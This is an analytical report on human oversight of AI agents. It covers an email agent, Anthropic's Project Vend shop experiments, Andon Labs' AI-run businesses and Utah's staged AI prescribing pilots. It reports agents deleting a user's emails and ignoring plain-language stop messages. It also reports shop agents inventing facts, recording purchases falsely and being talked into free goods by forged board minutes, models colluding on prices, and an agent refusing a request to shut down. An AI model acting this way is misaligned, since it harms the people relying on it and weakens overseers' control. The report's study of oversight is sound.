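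Yue's best guess is that her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the harness may replace earlier messages with a summary. She believes this summary left out her instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that she had already removed the instructions she could find telling the agent to be proactive, but thought she might have missed something.

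Yue had tested the arrangement for weeks on a small inbox, where it worked. She called her confidence in it a "rookie mistake". The test couldn't reveal a failure that happens only when a task outgrows the model's context window. A trial on a copy of the full inbox might have revealed it.

Yue's approval rule, like Lemkin's code freeze, was only an instruction. A control in the email system could have blocked every deletion until she confirmed it, regardless of what the summary contained. Afterwards the agent apologised and recorded the approval rule in its memory, which added another instruction but no technical limit.

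The stop command had a similar weakness. Yue was watching and noticed the problem within minutes, but her plain-language objections went to the same agent that was deleting her email. She regained control only by ending its processes on the host computer. A supervisor therefore needs a way to stop the agent that works even if the agent doesn't follow instructions, and that they can reach from wherever they are.

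Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford as saying that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox. Windows Central puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent tried to delete them. Whatever the total, neither the approval rule nor the stop messages worked.

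### Approving each step or watching

Requiring approval can prevent a harmful action, but only if the person reads the request. Watching the agent requires fewer decisions, but the person has to notice a problem and interrupt the agent before it does damage. Nobody could have interrupted the nine-second deletion at PocketOS in time. Watching is better suited to problems that develop over several minutes, such as an agent building the wrong feature.

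Developers seem to supervise coding agents mainly to keep them on task. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Fifty-seven percent said they watched the output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening, given by 65 percent, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Only 34 percent had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

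How closely people watch agents is uncertain. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) drew on mid-2025 interviews with 17 experienced developers and found that they rarely monitored agents in real time. Most relied on reviewing the finished work. They often gave agents small tasks, which may have made constant watching unnecessary. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so their habits may not be typical. Both studies depend on people's own accounts, and someone who says they watch an agent may only glance at it.

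Reviewing the finished code can also miss some of what an agent did, because the agent may have read a password or deleted a file without leaving any trace in the code. Even among developers in the survey who carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Only 20 percent of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

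People may pay more attention when they make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of its permission prompts. Users probably reject many plans because they prefer another design, but the rejections suggest that they read the plans. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a way to adjust how often agents consult users, surveyed 21 experienced users and found that 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones. A sound plan can still lead to a bad action, and Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers treating the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done.

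Better-designed approval prompts could also help. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They recommend letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action, and showing whether an action is reversible. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired.

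On this evidence, the best arrangement would use technical limits to prevent losses the deployer can't accept, automatic review for routine actions, and human approval for a small number of irreversible ones. People could watch for misunderstandings and keep a separate way to stop the agent. Anthropic advises governments not to require approval of every action. The evidence supports this advice, and European law doesn't generally require such approval. Anthropic proposes asking whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene effectively. This standard is reasonable, but Yue would have appeared to meet it until she tried to intervene.

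### Better supervision or less of it

Anthropic reads the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. It also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, and that Claude Code's default settings steered new users towards approvals. The interruption rate can't establish whether users are monitoring more actively.

Suppose a new user works through 100 turns with five approval prompts in each, refuses 3 percent of the prompts (15) and interrupts five turns, for a total of 20 interventions. An experienced user who has turned off the prompts interrupts nine of 100 turns. The experienced user's interruption rate is almost twice as high, but they intervene less than half as many times. Whether their supervision is worse depends on whether any of the missing interventions would have prevented harm.

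In the survey, Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and found no sign that they compensated with other safeguards. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were also more likely to approve actions without close review (70 percent, compared with 43 percent of the others). Those who knew of problems may simply use agents more, although the difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long they had used them. These are correlations in a sample that doesn't represent all developers.

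Another Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), gives some support to the opposite view. It examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions for verifiable signs of success, such as passing tests. By this measure, sessions by people with little knowledge of the task succeeded 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for those with intermediate or greater knowledge. Experts were also more likely to recover when a session ran into trouble. But these results concern knowledge of the task rather than experience with the agent, and a session can pass its tests even if the agent did something it shouldn't have.

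To test convincingly whether experienced users supervise agents better than new users, researchers would plant actions known to be out of bounds, and made harmless in advance, in the sessions of consenting users from both groups. Both groups would do comparable tasks in their usual modes. Researchers would then count how many planted actions each group stopped before they took effect, and how many legitimate actions it blocked. If new users stopped 40 of 100 planted actions and experienced users stopped 60 without blocking more legitimate ones, the experienced users would be supervising better. If experienced users stopped only 20, they would be supervising less, even if they interrupted the agent more often.

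Some of the planted actions should take effect within seconds, because a test with only slow mistakes would favour people who watch. Researchers should also count the automatic reviewer's blocks separately, so that users don't get credit for actions the software stopped. Following the same people from their first sessions to their several-hundredth would show whether experience changed them or whether careful users were more likely to stay. Anthropic's tester experiment also planted dangerous commands, but it compared people with software rather than new users with experienced ones.

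## A shop run by an AI, with and without set procedures

Most of the coding tasks described so far last minutes or hours, but a business has to run for months, and small mistakes add up. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. They gave the model wide freedom at first, then added set procedures and a second agent as its manager.

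### The first month

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, covers the first phase of an experiment, which lasted about a month. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the nickname Claudius, with instructions to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. It could search the web, and it kept notes because the shop's full history wouldn't fit in its context window.

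People did all the physical work. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge and charged the shop by the hour. They also acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent, Claudius, whose email tool couldn't send real emails. Claudius was free to set prices and choose stock, but it could buy things only through Andon Labs.

The shop lost money. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others made similar requests. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and the shop's steepest loss came from selling a batch for less than it had paid. Claudius also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

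Customers also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free items. It gave Anthropic employees 25 percent off, although they made up about 99 percent of its customers. At that discount, an item bought for $3 and priced at $4 would earn nothing on nearly every sale. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

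The AI made some things up. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It described a conversation with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked, and later promised to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic couldn't establish what triggered this last episode, which ended after about a day.

Claudius did find suppliers for unusual products, and it refused requests for harmful items. Anthropic attributed many of Claudius's mistakes to a lack of good tools and careful prompts, and suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to please customers. Anthropic concluded that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon".

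### Price checks, better records and an AI manager

The second phase changed almost everything at once. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December report on that phase, describes these differences:

| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 |
| Records | The agent's own notes | A customer database, and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost |
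| Quoting for a new product | Could name a price immediately | Had to research the price and delivery time first |
| Taking payment | At the checkout or by transfer | Could also collect payment before ordering |
| Agents | One | A shopkeeper, a manager and a designer of custom merchandise |
| Locations | San Francisco | San Francisco (two machines), New York and London |

Business improved, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, but Claudius still couldn't reliably make a profit on even the most popular items. A person also still had to be involved in spending, because Anthropic never gave the agent access to a payment system.

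The manager, another Claude agent named Seymour Cash, set sales targets and ruled on exceptions. After Seymour Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of items given away halved. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently but approved about eight times as many.

Other figures suggest this was too lenient. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled under Seymour. The shop keeps most of an item's price after a 20 percent discount, but none of it after a full refund. Counting only discounts would make the manager look strict, so the shop needed a single total for everything it gave up in discounts, refunds, credits and free goods.

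Seymour also made mistakes that ordinary software wouldn't. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a $15,000 target and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, about $64 too low. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning, and Anthropic had to rewrite the prompts to stop them. Anthropic judged that the shop may have started to make money despite its manager.

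Anthropic's explanation is that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Suppose Claudius proposes ten bad deals in every 100 requests, and the manager wrongly approves 20 percent of bad deals in general. If their mistakes are unrelated, about two of the ten go through. If the manager tends to misjudge the same deals as Claudius, nearly all ten could go through. A second agent adds protection only to the extent that it makes different mistakes or has different information.

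The merchandise agent, Clothius, was more useful. Anthropic attributes this partly to a clear division of work. Clothius designed and ordered products such as T-shirts, while Claudius concentrated on food and drink. Clothius even made some types of tungsten cube profitable, with help from a laser etching machine that Andon Labs had bought.

### What the procedures may have achieved

Anthropic lists "forcing Claudius to follow procedures" among its most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, the agent had to look up the supplier's price and delivery time before it answered. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory, because they help staff avoid common mistakes. They are especially useful for an agent that can announce a new policy and drop it within days.

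The price check probably helped, although no experiment tested it. Claudius had sold cubes at a loss because it quoted prices before looking up the cost, and the new procedure put that lookup first. The same reasoning doesn't extend to Claudius's other improvements, because a price check does nothing to stop an agent from inventing a colleague or giving in to a customer who begs for a discount.

The newer models could also have produced some of the gains in pricing. They might have checked costs without a reminder, or followed the same reminder more consistently. Anthropic's staff, who were the customers, had also begun to tire of asking for deals. Better records and new products may also have contributed. Anthropic kept adjusting the setup throughout, so there is no clean break between the phases.

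The two partners also seem to emphasise different causes. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) summarises, in Japanese, a September 2026 post in which Andon Labs explained its approach. According to that summary, the vending business became profitable as the models improved, and by the end of 2025 the best models could run one at a profit. Each partner may be right about part of the change.

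Some procedures also work only if the agent recognises when they apply, and a better-designed checklist might not remove this limit. An engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree to 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. A colleague then told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The deal was worth only $260, so a spending limit would probably have let it through. A rule to check the legality of unusual contracts would have helped only if the agent had recognised this one as unusual.

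### A comparison that would separate the causes

To find out what the procedures contributed, researchers would have to run both models with and without them. A good starting point is an Andon Labs test, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, in which each model runs a simulated vending business for a year and deals with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. The test compares models, so researchers would need to vary the procedures as well.

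Researchers could run Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 in three versions of the shop. The first would have no price-checking procedure. The second would put it in the prompt, as Anthropic did. In the third, the harness would hold back every quote until the agent had looked up the cost. All six combinations would use the same tools, starting balance and simulated customers, with no manager. The results might look like these invented figures for the share of sales made below cost:

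| | No procedure | Procedure in the prompt | Procedure enforced by the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30% | 12% | 3% |
| Newer model | 15% | 5% | 3% |

Project Vend in effect compared the top-left figure with the middle figure in the bottom row, a fall of 25 percentage points. If we add the procedure first, it accounts for 18 points and the newer model for 7. If we change the model first, the model accounts for 15 points and the procedure for 10. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the procedure helps the weaker model more. So even a perfect experiment may not give a single figure for how much of the fall was due to the procedure.

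The last column would be the most useful to a deployer. If both models do equally well when the harness enforces the check, the deployer doesn't need to consider which one is less likely to skip it.

Selling below cost is only one kind of failure, so researchers should count free goods, invented facts and human rescues separately. Some of the simulated customers should lie about discounts or forge documents. Five runs are enough for a rough average but can easily miss a rare collapse. If an agent gets through five runs without giving away its stock, the chance of a collapse could still be as high as 45 percent per run, at the 95 percent confidence level. Sixty runs without a collapse would lower that limit to about 5 percent.

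Real customers are more inventive than simulated ones, so the researchers should then repeat the comparison in offices. With several shops, they could assign the combinations at random and rotate them every few weeks, in case one office has more persistent customers than another.

### The newsroom that got everything for free

In mid-November 2025, The Wall Street Journal let Claudius run a vending machine in its newsroom for three weeks. The paper's columnist Joanna Stern stocked the machine and wrote about the trial in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. The machine had no sensors or door locks, so payment depended on customers' honesty. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own.

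The newsroom began with the older version, on Sonnet 3.7, which followed its rules while only a few people talked to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. After more than 140 messages, one of them persuaded Claudius to hold a day of free goods. Another cited a fake company rule and told it to stop charging, and every price dropped to zero. Claudius also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red. The newsroom later returned the PlayStation. A PlayStation costs several times the $80 limit, so either a person approved the purchase or the limit failed.

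After a week, Anthropic brought in the newer version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. At first this version refused price cuts and special orders. The reporter who had won the first free day then produced a forged company charter and forged board minutes. The minutes suspended Seymour's powers and all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, which accepted it after some discussion, and everything was free again.

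To Vima reports that Anthropic and Andon Labs thought Claudius might have lost track of its goals because its context window had filled up. Anthropic also said this model had fewer guardrails than the ones it offers to the public. Both factors may have contributed, but a longer memory wouldn't have helped the agents tell a real board decision from a forged one. They needed information from outside the conversation, such as a list of people authorized to suspend sales, stored where no customer could change it.

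The manager's approval was a procedure, but it depended on the agents' own judgement of who was in charge, so customers could get around it by changing that judgement. A checkout that required a code from a named person for any price below cost would have kept prices up, however convincing the forgery was. The agent wouldn't have invited people to take snacks without paying, though they could still have done so.

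Anthropic's automatic reviewer for Claude Code is partly protected against this problem because it doesn't see the agent's explanations. Seymour received the forged decision from Claudius, the agent it was supposed to supervise. Withholding Claudius's arguments might have made Seymour harder to persuade, but Seymour would still have had to judge the documents.

The trial is a poor guide to ordinary losses, because most shops don't have 70 customers trying to bankrupt them for fun. It is a better guide to what a determined fraudster could do, and just one could do serious harm to a shop open to the public before the shop learns to protect itself.

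### Andon Labs' later shops

In April 2026, Andon Labs moved on to businesses with premises and employees. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the opening hours and hired the staff. In Stockholm, an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, took charge of a café where people make and serve the coffee.

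Neither business was profitable by September. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from the news site SFGATE who found Andon Market empty on a sunny weekday afternoon, with $60,000 of the money left. Revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of goods by early May but had less than $5,000 of its budget left. High rents and wages would make both businesses hard for a human to run too, so the losses alone don't prove that the agents managed badly.

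Their individual mistakes are more informative. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, and the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. In San Francisco, Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up.

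*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a separate test in which about 25 journalists at Fortune used an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery. That looks like progress from the newsroom trial, but the journalists had been asking for things like firearms and marijuana, and even the first Claudius refused harmful items. An old weakness also remained, as Vendo lost track of orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the event. Checking its records against sellers' receipts would have exposed the false entries.

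### The employee who was late for 17 shifts

Andon Market's first dismissal shows how an AI manager can fail by doing too little. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that an employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna, the AI manager, had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no contractual action. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out.

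Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner, and argued that the case doesn't show an AI manager being more ruthless than a human one. That seems fair, but slow management can also hurt an employee if months of lateness without consequences suddenly become grounds for dismissal.

Approval rules couldn't have caught this lapse, because they apply only when an agent proposes something, and here the agent had failed to do so. A simple program that counted late arrivals and alerted both Luna and a person after the third would have worked better than an approval step. Claudius's reminder tool in the second phase served a similar purpose, but an agent has to remember to set a reminder.

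### Whether an AI manager can replace human supervision

In June 2026, Petersson told Fortune that AI agents were running real businesses without a human decision-maker. Petersson said of the vending machine, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." Andon Labs goes further in its Y Combinator company profile: "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." The company has a commercial interest in people believing this, since in September it opened Pion, its platform for running companies with agents, to outside users through a waiting list.

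The slogan is partly true. In Anthropic's approval experiment, professional testers let most of the dangerous commands through, and a bored shop owner might do no better. A manager agent can work at any hour and apply a numerical rule, such as a minimum margin, to every sale. Seymour cut discounts by 80 percent, which suggests that even a poor manager can enforce some rules.

But people still made or corrected many of the decisions in these shops. They stopped the onion contract, removed an employee whom Claudius had declared the real chief executive, and prompted Luna to enforce its own policy. According to SFGATE's reporter, people had to approve Luna's decisions. Andon Labs wrote in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that it could manually monitor almost every customer interaction with its vending machines because the network was small. Nobody could read everything the agents produced,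 so the company also used AI agents for oversight.

Employees also supervise the AI that manages them. The clerk at Andon Market sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check the back room, because that would leave the shop floor unattended. The clerk told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store", but also called Luna a "decent manager". Mona's baristas provided a similar check when they refused to cook the eggs. An online business with no staff would not have this check.

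Lichtenberg reports that the Stockholm café passed a Swedish labour inspection, which Petersson presents as a sign of how far the agents have come. The result is evidence that the café met the rules, but it doesn't show how much Mona contributed. In San Francisco, Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, which is a sensible protection because a mistake by Luna can't by itself cost anyone their wages.

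Better models will probably reduce the number of forgotten policies and exploding eggs. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and stronger models were available by August. But greater skill at business brings other problems. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines and could email one another. They began to coordinate prices, which would be illegal for real competitors in many countries. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, and a manager checking only the balance would have seen nothing wrong.

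An AI manager can therefore take over routine checks, preferably running on a different model from the agent it supervises. Someone outside the system still has to decide who holds authority and be able to stop the system. When a Fortune employee asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a person, it refused. That may have been correct, since a shop shouldn't close because a customer asks it to. But the owner would need a separate stop switch, just as Yue needed one for her inbox.

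Andon Labs could test its claim by publishing a log of every time a person reminded, corrected or overruled one of its agents, along with what would have happened otherwise. Luna's attendance policy would count as one intervention, as would each order a clerk ignored. If the log stayed nearly empty for a year and independent auditors found no serious mistakes that had been overlooked, the case for removing the human manager would be much stronger.

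## AI prescribing in Utah and the staged reduction of medical review

Utah has a more gradual plan than Andon Labs for taking people out of routine decisions. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI can prescribe acne treatments to adults who haven't visited a doctor. At first, a physician approves every prescription. If the AI does well, physicians will check its decisions only afterwards, and later only a sample of them. Singapore's guidance also recommends that agents earn their autonomy, but Utah has published numbers for it.

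### What Nolla's AI may prescribe

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax specific state rules for one company if the agency that regulates the field also signs the agreement. The office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it does this mainly to gather evidence on whether the rules should change. For Nolla, the other signatory is the Division of Professional Licensing, which oversees doctors' licences.

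The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the relief to the service in Nolla's proposal and safety protocol. Changing the protocol requires a written amendment signed by every party. Nolla may not sell patients' data, use its terms of service to disclaim liability for medical harm from the AI's outputs, or imply that the state endorses it.

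Utah can't waive federal law. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the law professor Sara Gerke asks whether the system is a medical device that needs review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and whether an AI can prescribe these drugs. The AI office replies that its agreements leave the FDA's authority intact, but this doesn't answer either question.

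The AI selects from preapproved treatments, using structured medical information and photographs of the patient's face. The list contains low-risk drugs applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It excludes pills, including hormonal treatments and isotretinoin, a powerful drug for severe acne. If the restriction works as Nolla describes, the AI could not prescribe isotretinoin even if its assessment were badly wrong, just as the refund agent could not pay out more than its credential allowed.

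The system must also block certain patients or pass them to a clinician. These "hard stops" apply to anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, and to people with organ impairment or another reason to avoid the drugs. They also apply to people with severe acne, defined as a score above 3.5 on the Investigator Global Assessment, which grades acne by its appearance. The hard stop for pregnancy presumably depends on the patient's answer, since a photograph can't show an early pregnancy, and she may not yet know she is pregnant. Patients can ask for a free consultation with a physician at any time.

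### The review schedules

The company and the state describe the schedule differently. In the company's version, reported by ASCO AI in Oncology, a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then issues prescriptions by itself while a physician reviews them daily. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that this second stage lasts until the 500th patient. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

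The state's version is stricter at the start. Two independent physicians approve every prescription, and a company can apply to move to the next stage only after at least 95 percent agreement and no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases". One hundred patients might be too few to meet that condition. The state's account also covers a physiotherapy pilot, which may explain some of the differences. Schedule B of Nolla's agreement contains its binding terms.

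Utah had already tried a staged schedule for renewing medications. The company Doctronic runs it under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The AI checks a prescription database for a newer dose or schedule, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a drug or change a dose. It must refer the case to a physician if the information conflicts or suggests a complication.

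| | First stage | Second stage | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, company's version | Approval for 100 patients | Daily review afterwards, to the 500th patient | Weekly sample |
| Nolla, state's version | Approval by two physicians | Weekly review afterwards | Monthly audit of at least 10% |
| Doctronic, original terms | Approval for 250 patients | Review afterwards for the next 1,000 | Monthly review of 5–10% |
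| Second renewal pilot | 250 cases, over 98% agreement | 1,000 cases, over 99% agreement | Monthly sample |

The last row comes from the Utah Department of Commerce, which justifies that pilot partly by citing a shortage of mental health providers. Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum results.

Doctronic's original threshold of 250 renewals was also too low for the range of drugs. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports 192 drugs, so 250 renewals would average 1.3 per drug. The state now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medications before that group can advance, and the AI office must still approve the move. This is a clear improvement, although one common drug could account for most of a group's 250 prescriptions.

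### What a run without errors can show

Suppose the AI makes a harmful error in a proportion p of cases, and the cases are independent. The chance of n cases in a row without an error is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95 percent upper bound is the error rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n.

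| Cases without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors per 10,000 patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 119 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but a perfect record with Nolla's first 100 patients would still be compatible with almost 300 errors in the next 10,000. An AI could also meet the 95 percent standard while disagreeing with its reviewers about five patients in 100. By the same kind of calculation, its true disagreement rate could then be as high as 10 percent.

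Rare, serious harms are the hardest to detect. If the AI seriously harmed one patient in 2,000, the chance of seeing no such case among the first 500 patients would be 78 percent. At that rate, a service that went on to treat 20,000 people would seriously harm about ten of them. If physicians were by then reviewing a random 10 percent of prescriptions, the chance that their sample contained none of those ten would be 35 percent.

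The bound also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If one physician misses a third of them, the bound after a clean record of 100 cases is about 4.4 percent instead of 3. Two physicians who each miss a third independently would both miss only a ninth, which lowers the bound to 3.3 percent. The state's requirement for two reviewers is therefore useful if neither sees the other's decision first, although both could still anchor on the AI's proposal.

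Some harm appears only after the review. A physician who checks a prescription the next morning can see whether the AI chose a reasonable cream, but not whether the patient's skin will react to it in the third week. Nolla would learn more by contacting a random sample of patients a month later than by having a physician reread their records.

### When the patients or the model change

A record from the first 100 patients applies to later patients only if the two groups are similar. Suppose ten of the first 100 have dark skin, on which redness is harder to see in a photograph. Even if the AI makes no mistakes with those ten, the upper bound on its error rate for patients with dark skin is 26 percent. If the service later advertises to a wider public, the overall figure of 3 percent could be badly misleading for these patients.

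The model may change too. In its proposal, Doctronic promises to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training and to update its guidelines regularly. These changes may help patients, but the system that completes the 1,250th renewal might differ from the one physicians examined at the start. A company could rerun the earlier cases on each new version, have physicians review every changed decision, and temporarily restore full physician approval if many decisions had changed.

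The final-stage samples can reveal a large rise in the error rate, but not quickly. If a model update raises the rate from 1 to 5 percent and a physician reviews 20 prescriptions a week, the chance of finding at least one error in a given week rises from 18 to 64 percent. Finding an error in one week would be weak evidence that the model had worsened, and hundreds of patients might receive prescriptions from the worse model before a pattern became clear.

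### What would stop or reverse the schedule

A company that misses a benchmark can't advance to the next stage, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. If there is a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach, the company must report it within 24 hours, pause the autonomous service and go back to having physicians review everything. Companies also file monthly safety summaries and quarterly reports on agreement rates, hard stops, escalations and complaints. Outside auditors examine decision logs that don't identify patients.

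The AI office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason. Most members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board have objected to the renewal scheme, but the board can only advise.

These rules work better for a single disaster than for a slow decline in agreement. The state's published answers give no agreement rate at which a pilot in its last stage would return to full review. If agreement slipped from 97 to 92 percent and nobody was seriously hurt, officials would have to decide what to do without a threshold set in advance. The automatic return also depends on someone reporting the harm, and a patient whose face stings may throw the cream away without telling anyone.

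The AI office says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating fewer cases. It is less clear that this holds for Doctronic. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the company charges $4 per renewal and can send patients whom the AI doesn't clear to a free video visit with a physician. A visit normally costs $39, so each of these escalations uses physician time the company could have sold. One of Doctronic's benchmarks is also the share of requests that the AI approves. Auditors should therefore check the cases that the AI handled by itself as well as those it escalated, although none of this shows that Doctronic escalates too rarely.

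### Results from the renewal scheme

Nolla's headline figure is that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations, but it comes from before the pilot's launch in October. Doctronic has a longer record. Its AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of early cases and escalated the other 28 percent, according to TechTarget. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in the remaining 9 percent.

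In 1,000 requests, this would mean about 65 renewals that the AI was ready to issue but a physician would have held back. In the first stage, the physician can ask for the missing test before the pharmacy receives anything, but in the second stage the patient could already have the pills. The same result would fall short of both the 95 percent standard for new prescriptions and the 98 percent standard in the second renewal pilot.

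However, a request for more information doesn't mean the renewal was dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no known serious safety incidents after about three months of live use. Doctronic rated the disagreements as "minor-to-moderate risk" at most. Outside testers found potential weaknesses when they deliberately tried to misuse the system, but the office judged that ordinary users were unlikely to come to harm. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

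Utah state officials added in *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, and that the system was generally overcautious. If physicians agree with one another only about 91 percent of the time, the AI's score matches a colleague's, but a physician couldn't pass the 98 percent test in the second renewal pilot either, unless that pilot counts only more serious disagreements. The comparison is most useful if the physicians decide before they see the AI's recommendation.

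The evidence is limited because the results rested on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* found the program still in its first stage after seven months, with an independent review under way. A physician had to approve every renewal in that stage, so the figures are encouraging about the AI's recommendations but can't show what happens once physicians stop approving them in advance. The state has also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms.

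### Physicians' objections and the case for access

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the medical board's 14 members asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. Officials refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They argued that the pilot met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal, and said the board should have deliberated in a public meeting.

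The reply is persuasive about the first stage, but the board was worried that the AI would eventually authorise renewals without enough clinical oversight. A physician's approval in April couldn't make that later stage safe. For the later stage, officials relied on the requirement to demonstrate safety first, random sampling and their power to cancel. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the AI office, so its members can at least comment on new proposals before the state approves them.

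The American College of Physicians objects that a renewal request can be a chance to notice a worsening illness or a complication, and that agreement rates alone can't establish that an AI is safe to work independently. This is right, because a physician who sees only the answers the AI collected can agree with it and miss the same problem. In an example quoted in Drug Topics (2026), a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but the AI can't.

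Doctronic responds that ordinary renewals are often no more thorough. Its proposal claims that clinicians frequently renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the AI's questions could be an improvement even though it can't take a blood pressure reading. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes a similar comparison. When considering whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's existing health records, officials weighed the advantages of those records against what clinicians usually know when they renew a drug. But hurried doctors are a low standard, and the state could reasonably ask more of a system with unlimited time.

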